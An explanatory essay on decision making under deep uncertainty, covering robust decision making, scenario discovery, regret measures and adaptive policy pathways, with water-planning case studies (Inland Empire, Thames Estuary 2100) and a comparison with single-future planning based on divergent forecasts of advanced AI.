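# Decision making under deep uncertainty compared with planning for one assumed AI future

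## What deep uncertainty is, and what it means to plan inside one assumed future

Decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) is a family of methods for choosing a plan when the people involved cannot settle on a forecast. It developed mostly in water management and climate adaptation, where engineers must size a reservoir or a dike for decades of weather that nobody can predict well. Analysts who use these methods look for a plan that performs acceptably across many futures, or one that they can change in time, rather than the best plan for the most likely future. A future here is one complete set of assumptions about how the world develops.

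People who work on the safety of advanced AI also plan for a future that nobody can predict well, but in much of their strategy writing they assume one fairly specific near-term future and work out what to do in it. Others assign probabilities to several futures and weigh their plans accordingly. It is unclear whether the water planners' methods would help with AI, mainly because few quantitative models connect an AI policy to its results, whereas hydrologists can compute fairly well what a bigger reservoir does.

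### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

A roulette player faces ordinary risk. Everyone at the table knows how many slots the wheel has, accepts that the ball is equally likely to land in each, and knows what each bet pays. Decision theorists write such a choice as a table, with a row for each available act, a column for each way the world might turn out, and a consequence in every cell. The philosopher Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, uses this table to set out the orthodox rule of choice. Give each column a probability and each cell a utility (a number for how good that consequence is), then pick the act with the highest expected utility:

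EU(act) = Σ p(state) × u(act, state), summed over all the states.

The rule works only if somebody can fill in the table. Under deep uncertainty, they can't. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the RAND Corporation (an American policy research institute), gave the definition that RAND still uses almost word for word. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of the following:

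- the models that describe how the main driving forces shape the future;
- the probability distributions for the key variables in those models;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

One gap is enough to meet the definition, which covers two different conditions, not knowing and not agreeing. Suppose every member of a committee holds a precise probability for some event, but their numbers are far apart. The committee is deeply uncertain even though no single member feels that way, because it has no shared number to put into the formula. Of the two conditions, disagreement fits AI forecasting better.

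In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can calculate, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Deep uncertainty is broader because it includes disputes about how the system works and what counts as a good result. In an encyclopedia entry on the subject, Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel list doubt about a model's structure and disagreement among experts over probabilities as cases that probabilities cannot handle, and they consider these cases more important and harder. Many decision theorists would dispute that probabilities cannot handle them. An analyst can always assign a probability to a model being right, and, as Helgeson notes, theorists have also developed rules for people who hold a set of probability functions, or none. The current disagreement is about whether the resulting numbers contain enough information to act on.

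### "Predict, then act", and the reverse order

Most formal planning follows an order that DMDU researchers call "predict, then act", in which planners forecast the future and then choose the plan that suits the forecast. In climate adaptation, this means projecting a region's climate in as much detail as possible and then devising options to match. Helgeson describes two ways this can go wrong. First, the projections are expensive, and scientists must decide which variables to get right before anyone knows which ones matter to the decision. Second, if the projections are overconfident, planners will consider too narrow a set of options from the start.

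The Channel Tunnel is a standard cautionary example. Most forecasts of its passenger numbers left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts ferry companies would make in response. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, traffic had still not reached the forecast level.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, its current introduction to the field, is harsher. It argues that demanding a prediction before acting makes experts overconfident, shuts some people out of the discussion and breeds public distrust. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, makes a similar case. RAND is hardly neutral, since it developed one of the main alternatives. Also, a failed forecast does not by itself show that another method would have led to a better choice.

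The alternative is to begin with a plan and ask under which conditions it fails. Helgeson explains this with a simplified example, which Casey Brown and colleagues published in 2012, about the reservoirs that supply greater Boston. The steps are roughly these:

1. Take a concrete plan. Here it is to leave the reservoirs as they are.
2. Set a standard. The system should have at least a 95% chance of fully meeting demand in any given year.
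3. Model that reliability as a function of average yearly temperature and rainfall. Warmth matters because more water is lost to the air.
4. Vary both inputs, in this case warming from 0 to 7 °C and rainfall from 10% below today's to 30% above, and draw the line at which reliability drops below 95%.

The line divides the climates on the chart into "too dry" and "wet enough". Climate scientists then only have to judge which side Boston is likely to end up on, instead of supplying a detailed forecast. People who disagree about the details may well agree on which side it will be.

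But the two-way split is a poor guide to how much damage a failure would cause, because "too dry" covers both climates in which the system just misses its standard and climates in which it fails badly. The line also applies to only one plan, so a larger reservoir would need a new line. The more important limitation for what follows is that step 3 requires a model that people trust.

### Where the methods come from

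In a 2003 study written at RAND's centre for long-range policy, Lempert and colleagues proposed asking which actions today would serve long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. Their worked example was global sustainable development, and they wanted computers to generate anywhere from hundreds to millions of scenarios for it.

A second line of work developed in the Netherlands, at Delft University of Technology and the water research institute Deltares. Researchers there paid more attention to when decisions should be made and how a plan should change over time. Water planners had reason to be interested in both lines of work. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, an article in a water-planning journal, describes them as facing shifting physical conditions and unpredictable social and economic change at the same time.

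The main methods are these:

- In robust decision making, the RAND method, analysts run a plan through a very large number of computed futures and search the results for the conditions in which it fails.
- In dynamic adaptive planning, planners start with an initial plan, watch chosen indicators, and prepare responses for when an indicator reaches a set value.
- In dynamic adaptive policy pathways, they map possible sequences of actions, each of which serves until conditions reach the point at which it no longer meets its objective.
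- In info-gap decision theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed, they start from a best estimate and measure how far reality could stray from it before a plan misses its required standard.
- In decision scaling, the approach behind the Boston example, they work back from a failure threshold to the climates that would cause the failure, and only then use climate projections to judge how likely those climates are.
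- In engineering options analysis, they put a money value on flexibility, for instance on building a structure so that someone can enlarge it later.

These methods differ more than their shared name suggests. Info-gap theory needs a central estimate as its starting point, and decision scaling reintroduces probabilities at the end. Jan Kwakkel of Delft, in i2Insights' *Managing deep uncertainty*, acknowledges many technical differences but observes that practitioners increasingly draw on several methods at once. All of them take effort, which tends to be worthwhile when the uncertainty is deep, planners have many options, and the system is complicated enough to surprise experts.

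### Planning inside one future

Single-world planning means working out what to do inside one assumed future. The term is a descriptive label that people who plan this way do not generally use. In AI safety, the assumed future nearly always contains transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, though authors differ on the exact threshold. The best-known version is Holden Karnofsky's "nearcast", in which transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's.

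A planner might assume that within eighteen months a leading company will have an AI system that can do the company's research, and then ask what the company should test beforehand, who should have access to the system, and what the company should do if a test goes badly. The assumption makes these questions specific enough to answer.

Planning inside one assumed future resembles "predict, then act", except that someone who predicts and then acts believes the forecast, or at least treats it as the best available. A single-world planner can assume a future without thinking it likely, and the resulting recommendations then apply only if that future occurs. Problems arise when a reader ignores this condition and spends money or passes laws as though it already held. How serious they are depends on how many other futures are still credible and whether the same actions would be useful in them.

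### Current forecasts of advanced AI

As of mid-November 2026, published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are decades apart. The earliest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows it down. LEAP, a panel of experts and practised forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a much later date. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) lists LEAP's definition and median alongside those of other forecasters. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports on the latest round, which had 1,580 respondents.

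| Forecasters | Date | Event, as they define it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: roughly, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
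| LEAP panel, in Lee | Answers from April–May 2026 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI): beats a top-tenth expert at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | Answers from December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence: machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | Answers from December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 |

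Differing definitions explain some of the spread. The two AI Impacts questions sound nearly equivalent, yet their answers are 56 years apart, and the researchers who ran the survey are not sure why. But definitions can't explain all of it. Apart from LEAP's ceiling on cost, Top-Expert-Dominating AI is if anything a higher bar than LEAP's AGI, yet its forecast date is much earlier. In October 2026, an online survey by the news site Cybernews gave 103 researchers the same definition of AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, while 3.9% thought nobody could ever build it. The percentages are rough because the sample was small, but wording alone is unlikely to produce such a split.

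Age explains another part, since the LEAP and AI Impacts answers both predate a report of 5 November 2026 by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR spent eleven weeks examining research inside the AI company Anthropic. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI itself. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

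The METR report was the largest single reason the AI Futures group abruptly changed its forecast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive settings of the group's own model had implied a probability below 4% that AI would speed up progress this much by November. The group had already changed its forecast once that year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence comes in, but a planner who had assumed either date would have needed a new plan within the year.

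The METR report has not produced agreement either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would leave, and equally bad if it relies on a 2027 arrival and has no fallback. Naam is much more skeptical of the early dates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks than the forecasts assume, and that the gap is growing.

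The record of past forecasts helps a little in choosing between them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give the later dates less weight than the reputation of their sources might suggest. But it is weak evidence about 2050, because a forecaster can be right about the next eighteen months and still be wrong about where the trend ends.

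The timing of advanced AI looks like deep uncertainty in the "cannot agree" sense, at least for now, though another year or two of evidence could rule out the earliest dates or confirm them. People who agreed on the date could still disagree about whether a given safety policy would work. That is a disagreement about models, and it is probably harder to settle than the one about timing.

### Three ways to plan, and where they part

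Someone who has to choose an AI policy now could test candidate policies against many futures, early and late, and favour those that work in many of them or that she can revise as evidence arrives. She could instead plan in detail for one future, probably a near one because it leaves the least time to prepare. Or she could assign a probability to each date, as the philosopher Toby Ord and Kokotajlo both do, and direct her effort where it has the highest expected value.

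The choice depends partly on how much she trusts a probability for AI by 2030. If it summarises real evidence, ignoring it wastes information, and a plan that treats 2027 and 2060 alike may spend too much on the less likely one. If it mostly reflects who was asked and how, a plan tuned to it is fragile. The choice also depends on whether anyone can build a model of AI development good enough to test policies, or can do without one. Planning inside a single future requires less from models, but its value depends on how well the advice applies to the futures left out. A plan that changes with the evidence helps only if the evidence comes while there is still time to pass a law or secure a data centre.

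## Robust decision making: testing a plan against many computed futures

The analysts in the Boston example varied only two inputs, so they could draw the line between success and failure on a chart. Most plans depend on more inputs, and nobody can draw that chart when six or thirty of them are uncertain. Robust decision making (RDM), which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, uses a computer search instead.

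### Lempert's case for working backward

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, accept that starting with a forecast works well when it is accurate and undisputed. Otherwise, besides the overconfidence already described, they expect gridlock, because participants argue about projections instead of solutions. A policy's opponents can also easily cast doubt on a forecast, such as a rainfall projection, without discussing whether the policy is good.

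Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, proposes that people agree on a decision rather than on the assumptions behind it. Someone who expects a wet century and someone who expects a dry one may both accept a plan that works in either. Such a plan may not exist, or it may cost more than either of them will pay, but they would still learn which part of their disagreement affects the choice.

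Analysts who work backward from a plan also use models differently. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues who favoured combat simulations to predict the coming war. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and the colleagues had two months to do the analysis. They declined, saying their models provided insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what such insight was worth if nobody could trust the predictions. Lempert thinks the sceptics should have asked instead whether the simulations could help the British decide which forces to bring and how to use them.

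A model used like this is exploratory. Analysts run it many times to see what follows from each set of assumptions, without claiming that any run is a forecast. A single run supports only a conditional statement, for instance that if rainfall drops by 15% and a recycling plant opens late, this plan will leave the city short of water. Such a statement is easier to justify than a forecast, but it still depends on how well the model represents the water system. If the modellers have the link between rainfall and groundwater wrong, every run will repeat the error, however many they do.

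### Framing the decision and running the plans

The people with a stake in the decision first sit down with the analysts and sort it into four parts, which RAND abbreviates as XLRM:

- X, the exogenous uncertainties: things that affect the outcome and that the planners do not control, such as rainfall.
- L, the policy levers: the actions they could take.
- R, the relationships: how the levers and uncertainties together produce outcomes, usually in the form of a simulation model.
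- M, the measures of success: what the planners care about, such as cost or reliability.

Sorting takes some judgement. Whether a water agency's own recycling programme will meet its growth target belongs under X if the agency might miss it, even though the programme's growth looks like a lever.

Next, the analysts create futures by choosing a value for every X, and run each plan through each future. They spread the futures across the whole plausible range of each input instead of clustering them around the expected value, because they are looking for failures. Each row of the resulting database holds one plan, one set of assumptions and the plan's scores under those assumptions.

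They also have to decide what counts as a failure. One option is to satisfice, meaning to accept any plan that meets a set standard, such as a maximum cost or a legal limit on pollution. But when futures differ greatly, a fixed standard may not help much. In a severe enough drought every plan misses it, and counting those failures does not help anyone choose. Regret avoids this problem, because it compares a plan only with the other plans in the same future:

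regret(plan, future) = max over all plans of value(any plan, future) − value(plan, future)

In words, it is the best value that any available plan reaches in a future, minus the value that this plan reaches there. A university course, in *Lecture 04* (2025), adapts the formula from a 2007 paper by Lempert and Myles Collins. Here is an invented example, in which a town is choosing a reservoir and the values are net benefits in millions of dollars:

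| Plan | Value if dry | Value if wet | Regret if dry | Regret if wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reservoir | 50 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Small reservoir | 10 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Small reservoir that the town can enlarge | 40 | 35 | 10 | 5 |

If the town will tolerate a regret of up to 15, only the third plan is acceptable in both futures, though it is not the best in either. RDM analysts often choose in roughly this way, looking for the plan that stays within a limit in the most futures. Other decision rules can rank the same plans differently.

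A plan's regret depends on which other plans it is compared with. If an engineer proposed a design worth 70 in the dry future, the large reservoir's regret there would rise from 0 to 20 and the enlargeable one's from 10 to 30, so neither would still pass. A plan can therefore have low regret just because nobody thought of a good alternative.

### Finding the conditions in which a plan fails

Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. A committee can't do much with a list of 200 failures, each with a dozen input values. Scenario discovery is a computer search for the few conditions that best describe the failures, such as "rainfall down by at least 10% and imports cut". Each condition limits one input to part of its range, so together they define a box in the space of all the inputs. In RDM, a scenario is such a box, whereas in traditional scenario planning it is a story that someone writes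 in advance.

The usual search algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It works roughly as follows, according to the documentation of TMIP-EMAT, a software toolkit for exploratory modelling:

1. Start with a box that contains every future.
2. For each input, try cutting a thin slice off the top of its range, and then a thin slice off the bottom.
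3. Compare all these slightly smaller boxes, and keep the one in which the concentration of failures has improved the most.
4. Repeat with that box until a stopping rule applies.

The method is called "patient" because each cut removes only a small share of the remaining futures, perhaps a tenth or less, so one bad cut has little effect on the result. After it finds a box, the analyst can set aside the futures inside and search the rest for a second box.

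Two scores measure how good a box is. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, a talk about his adaptation of PRIM for RDM, defines them as follows:

- coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures
- density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

Suppose the box in our example holds 180 futures, and the plan fails in 150 of them and succeeds in 30. The box's coverage is 150/200, or 75%, and its density is 150/180, or 83%. Someone who was sure that the box's conditions would not occur could be fairly confident in the plan, but not completely, since it also fails in 50 of the 820 futures outside the box, or about 6%.

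Shrinking the box further tends to raise its density and lower its coverage. In EMA Workbench's software tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, 89 of the 882 futures are of interest. PRIM finds a box with a density of 100%, but it captures only 45 of the 89 and restricts six inputs, which makes it hard to explain to a committee. Bryant therefore adds a third criterion, interpretability, which gets worse as the number of boxes and restricted inputs grows. No general formula weighs the three criteria against each other. PRIM produces a series of candidate boxes and a person picks one, so two competent analysts could draw somewhat different scenarios from the same runs.

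### Weighing the plans and revising them

Once people know where a plan fails, they can ask what they would have to believe to prefer a different one. Lempert and colleagues illustrate this with terrorism insurance. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress offered them a federal guarantee against very large losses. In 2007, Congress had to decide whether to renew the guarantee, and a central concern was whether renewal would cost or save taxpayers money.

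RAND's analysts varied 17 inputs over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion, and how much a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay them nothing, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Almost any other assumption about compensation would have reversed that conclusion. So a legislator who accepted the standard estimate of attack risk mainly had to judge whether Congress would leave uninsured owners with nothing after a catastrophe, which legislators are well placed to do. Congress renewed the guarantee, and by RAND's own assessment, its analysis contributed significantly to the debate.

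Analysts can bring probabilities back in at this stage. An early RDM study, which Lempert (2025) still uses to demonstrate the method in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, compared a carbon tax with a combination of a carbon tax and subsidies for clean technology. The researchers ran both policies through 1,611 futures. The tax alone did better when climate damage was low and new technology spread with little hindrance. The combination did better otherwise, and was only slightly worse where the tax won. The researchers then charted which policy came out ahead for each pair of probabilities of high climate damage and slow technology adoption. Two people who assigned different probabilities would quite often both find that the combination came out ahead.

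The last step is to change the plan so that it performs better under the conditions that make it fail. Analysts may add an action now, or prepare one for later and specify what would trigger it. They then test the new plan against the futures again, since a change that helps in a drought may cause a problem elsewhere. Most studies repeat the process at least once.

### The Inland Empire Utilities Agency

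The Inland Empire Utilities Agency sells water wholesale and treats wastewater in a fast-growing part of Southern California. At the time of the study it served about 800,000 people and expected up to 300,000 more by 2025. Its 2005 plan called for a 75% increase in groundwater use and a more than sixfold increase in recycled wastewater, which then made up about 1% of supply. The planners had not considered climate change. In 2007, RAND researchers helped them test the plan against it, in work that Lempert and Groves (2010), in *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change*, describe. In XLRM terms, the problem looked like this:

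| Part | Inland Empire |
|---|---|
| X, uncertainties | Future climate; how much rain seeps down into the aquifers; how climate change affects imported water; whether the agency meets its recycling goal; whether it meets its groundwater goal; how much water new technology saves |
| L, levers | The 2005 plan, plus storing more surplus water for dry years, recycling sooner, adding more water to the aquifers, and improving efficiency |
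| R, relationships | A computer model of the region's water supply and demand |
| M, measures | The cost of supplying water plus the cost of any shortages, over 35 years |

The researchers took their climate inputs from 21 global climate models. According to RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008), these suggested that by 2030 summers would be 0.1 to 2 °C warmer. Winter precipitation could rise by roughly 10% but was more likely to fall, by up to 20%. The researchers then resampled old local weather records to produce hundreds of artificial weather sequences that matched these trends.

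*Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert 2008) began with four traditional scenarios, which paired each of two climates with the agency either meeting or missing its goals for recycling and groundwater replenishment. There were no shortages in the slightly wetter climate. In the hot, dry one, there were shortages in 19% of years if the agency met its goals and in 42% if it missed them. This suggested that the agency should concentrate on meeting its goals.

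The larger analysis gave a different answer. The researchers ran the plan through 200 futures and counted it as a failure if the total cost exceeded $3.75 billion, about 20% more than the plan would cost if all of the agency's assumptions held. They priced shortages at about two and a half times the current cost of imported water. In one of the bad futures, supply cost $3.4 billion and shortages another $1.9 billion. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures, and scenario discovery picked out three conditions:

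- precipitation falls by 10% or more;
- the amount of rain that seeps into the aquifers falls by 3% or more;
- climate change affects imported water more than expected.

Whether the agency met its own goals was not among them. One analysis measured shortage years and the other measured total cost, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But the main driving forces in the four scenarios were chosen by judgement, and the search found other ones.

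Lempert and colleagues conclude that the plan is in trouble only if all three conditions occur together and should otherwise do reasonably well. This seems a little too reassuring. According to Lempert's 2008 slides, the three conditions explain 70% of the high-cost cases. If that figure is the coverage, around 36 of the 120 failures happened without all three conditions occurring together.

The researchers then compared nine plans: the original, four versions with extra actions from the start, and four that the agency would also update over time. To update a plan, the agency would check every five years how far supply exceeded demand. If the margin fell below a set level, it would invest in more efficiency and capture more storm water. The table shows four of the results.

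| Plan | Futures above $3.75 billion, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 2005 plan, never changed | About 120 |
| 2005 plan with updates | About 30 |
| Faster recycling and more dry-year storage, with updates | About 25 |
| All the improvements at once, no updates | Almost none |

Most of the gain came from the updating rule, without any extra action at the start. Lempert and Groves put the reduction in high-cost outcomes at 72%. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because the simulated agency always acts once the margin crosses the threshold, whereas a real agency might dispute the figures or delay in the hope of another wet winter.

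The reason not to make all the improvements at once is less obvious. According to RAND, the agency estimated that many local options, including greater efficiency, would be cheaper than imports, so acting early could save money as well as reduce risk. The argument for waiting was that doing everything immediately would use up staff time and political goodwill, but nobody had measured either. Lacking better cost data, the researchers ranked the plans by how hard they would be to carry out. The final choice therefore depended largely on a judgement that the model did not include.

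Accounts of that choice differ. Lempert and colleagues write that the agency chose the third plan in the table, with faster recycling and more dry-year storage. In earlier slides, Lempert instead mentions more near-term spending on efficiency. Both versions include monitoring and later adjustment. Participants in the agency's workshops found the RDM results more useful for planning than the traditional scenarios, but they strongly disagreed that the results were easy to explain to decision-makers.

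### The analyst still chooses the ranges and the sample

A sceptic could say that RDM still depends on a forecast and only hides it. The analyst decides how far each input can vary and which combinations to run. Counting failures gives every future in the sample equal weight, which is hard to distinguish from assigning each one the same probability. In the earlier example, an analyst who dropped 400 futures in which the plan succeeds would raise its failure rate from 20% to 33% without learning anything about the world.

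RAND states that all 200 futures in the Inland Empire study had declining precipitation, even though the climate models allowed for an increase. The 120 failures therefore don't mean a 60% chance of failure, though readers who see only the headline numbers could easily think they do. After the last workshop, 40% of participants considered bad climate outcomes for the agency more likely than they had before. They may have been reacting to the climate projections, which were real evidence, but some may have read the share of failures as a probability. Leaving out wetter futures also excludes those in which extra investment is most likely to be wasted. Uncertain Futures, a website that summarises the study, lists a wet future with successful recycling as a second weakness of the 2005 plan, because the agency would have built more supply than it needed.

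Defenders of RDM can answer that its main product is the set of conditions under which a plan fails, not the count. People can combine a finding such as "This plan gets into trouble if precipitation falls by 10% and two other things go wrong" with their own views about how likely those conditions are. Defenders can also point out that a forecaster makes a stronger assumption than someone who picks a range. In the insurance case, the two government agencies had in effect chosen a single value, and their conclusion depended on it. Participants who distrust the ranges can ask for wider ones.

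Analysts can also search for futures that would overturn their conclusions. In the carbon tax study, the researchers based their results on six of the model's thirty uncertain inputs. They then had an algorithm search the other inputs for counter-examples. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found no plausible ones.

The defence works well for the conditions in which a plan fails, which should change little if the analyst samples more heavily from one part of the range. It is weaker when someone ranks plans by how many futures they fail in, because that number depends directly on the sample, though analysts can check whether the ranking changes under different weights. Bryant listed sample design, and its effect on which scenarios look significant, among the subjects that needed more theoretical work. No sampling method can account for a factor that the modellers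 left out.

### When the method is worth the effort

RDM's developers recommend it when uncertainty is deep, planners have a rich set of options, and the system is complex enough to need simulation. If the forecasts are good and nobody disputes them, the uncertainty is not deep and planners can use the forecasts.

Options matter because knowing where a plan fails is of little use to someone who can't change it. The Inland Empire agency could combine several improvements and postpone some of them, so it had many ways to act on the results. An official who could only approve or reject a single project would have gained less, though she might still have learned what her decision depended on.

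People can often find the weak points of a simple system by discussion, without thousands of simulation runs. In a complex system, some conditions may do harm only in combination, as happened in the Inland Empire, and people are poor at spotting such combinations by intuition. But building a suitable model is expensive, and many organisations that could otherwise use RDM cannot afford it. The Inland Empire researchers adapted an existing water-planning package, and the physics of rain and groundwater gave them a reasonable idea of what to include. AI development is complex enough to need simulation, but a trustworthy simulation of it may not exist.

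## Adaptive pathways: plans that change when a limit comes near

In the Inland Empire study, most of the improvement came from a rule for updating the plan. Dutch researchers made such rules the core of their method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways (DAPP). In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) observe that planners usually write a fixed plan, then change it without preparation when events surprise them. The researchers want planners to work out the likely changes beforehand, including which action could follow which and what someone must do now to keep later actions possible.

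The method combines two older ones. It takes indicators and prepared responses from adaptive policymaking, and a way of mapping sequences of actions from adaptation pathways.

### The condition stays the same and the date moves

An adaptation tipping point is the condition at which an action stops meeting its objective and another must replace it. Suppose a dike protects a town to the legal standard until the sea has risen by 50 cm. This limit depends on the dike and the standard, so it is the same in every future, but the date the sea reaches it depends on how fast the sea rises. At 5 mm a year, the dike meets the standard for 100 years, and at 10 mm a year, for 50.

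Haasnoot and colleagues call this date the action's "sell-by date". Analysts can estimate it by simulating the action in many possible futures, in which climate and society change year by year, and noting when it first fails in each. Haasnoot and colleagues consider a rough estimate sufficient, such as that an action will last about 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

Separating the condition from the date makes some disagreements easier to handle. Two engineers who expect different rates of sea-level rise can agree on the 50 cm limit. They will still disagree about when the town needs a new dike, but sea-level measurements will gradually show who is right.

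### How to read a pathways map

A pathways map looks like a metro map. Time runs from left to right, and each action has its own horizontal line, which ends in a terminal at the action's tipping point. Circles mark transfer stations, where planners can switch from one action to another. Any route from the left edge to the right is a pathway, and every pathway meets the minimum standard. A scorecard next to the map lists the pathways' costs and side effects, which people use to choose between them.

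In the founding paper's example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Planners can then switch to any of four actions:

- A or D, each of which lasts for the full 100 years in every future.
- B, which lasts only about five years, after which they must switch again.
- C, which lasts for the full 100 years in most futures but fails early in one of them, Scenario X.

B makes sense only if it is cheap or if planners expect to learn something important within those five years. Choosing C is a bet that Scenario X won't happen, but if it does, planners can still switch to A, B or D. The main advantage of the map over a list of options is that people can see what they could do next if their choice stops working.

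When conditions change faster, each action on the map reaches its limit sooner. The mapmaker can show this by drawing several time axes under one map, one for each future. The map works best with a single main objective, because a route that is good for flood safety may be bad for water supply.

### Starting early enough

At a terminal, the next action must already be working, so planners have to start on it earlier. How much earlier depends on the lead time, the time between deciding on an action and the action taking effect. They therefore watch a signpost, such as the local sea level, and set a trigger, the value at which they begin the prepared change. For an indicator that rises steadily:

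trigger = tipping point − (yearly rise × lead time)

If the town in the example needs 15 years to plan and build a new dike, the sea will rise by 7.5 cm in that time at the slow rate and 15 cm at the fast one. The trigger should therefore be 42.5 cm or 35 cm, respectively. A cautious town would choose 35 cm, but if the slow rate turned out to be right, the town would start work 15 years sooner than necessary.

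The plan still needs a forecast, but only for the lead time rather than the whole century. It depends more on that forecast when the lead time is longer and change is faster, so triggers would be harder to set for AI than for sea level rise.

When a plan reaches a trigger, planners may switch to another pathway, defend the existing plan, correct it, or take advantage of an unexpected opportunity. They reassess the whole plan if its main assumptions no longer hold.

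Some actions are worth taking now only because they keep later ones possible. A government might restrict building on land that a wider dike would need, or pay for research into crops that tolerate salt. Haasnoot and colleagues want the plan to list these actions separately from those that are useful immediately and those that can wait.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The best-known adaptive plan, which predates the 2013 paper, protects London from storm tides. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, developed it with its partners, and the government approved it in 2012. Storm tides occur when a high tide coincides with low-pressure weather and extra water enters the estuary from the North Sea. Operators then close the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) lists the other defences, which include smaller barriers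 and 350 km of walls and embankments.

The planners did not know how high extreme water levels would get. They were also choosing structures that last for decades and cost a great deal that nobody can recover. Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise* gives these as the reasons for using pathways. The London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) sets out four options for the Barrier's future:

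- improve the existing Barrier;
- improve it and add areas that can store floodwater;
- build a new barrier;
- build a barrier with locks, so that ships can pass even if operators close it often.

The plan's alternative pathways let it adapt to more than 4 m of sea-level rise, according to the London Climate Change Partnership (2021). That is well above the rise of up to 1.15 m by 2100 that the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) gives for a high climate scenario. *Adaptation thresholds and pathways for tidal flood risk management in London*, which looks ahead to 2300, identifies two limits further out. At one, London would need pumps beside a movable barrier to drain the Thames. At the other, it could avoid flooding only by closing the barrier permanently and pumping the entire river past it.

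*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* describes how the planners connected changes in the estuary to decisions. They chose indicators for each driver of change, such as the climate. For each indicator, they found the thresholds at which someone would have to intervene, then listed possible interventions for each threshold and estimated their lead times.

For example, when to raise the defences downstream of the Barrier depends on the water level at Southend, near the river's mouth. Engineers estimate the level that has a 0.1% chance of being exceeded in any year. When that estimate passes 5.24 m above the national reference height, the first stage of work must be in place. This stage raises defences by 0.3 or 0.6 m, depending on the location, and adds new ones at Gravesend.

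The plan has ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, and the people and property on the floodplain. The Environment Agency checks them every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The first full update, in 2023, changed several dates. The table combines figures from the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and the London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023).

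| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | By 2040 | By 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning that work | 5 years | 10–15 years |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Choose the Barrier's upgrade or replacement | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | By 2070 | By 2070 |

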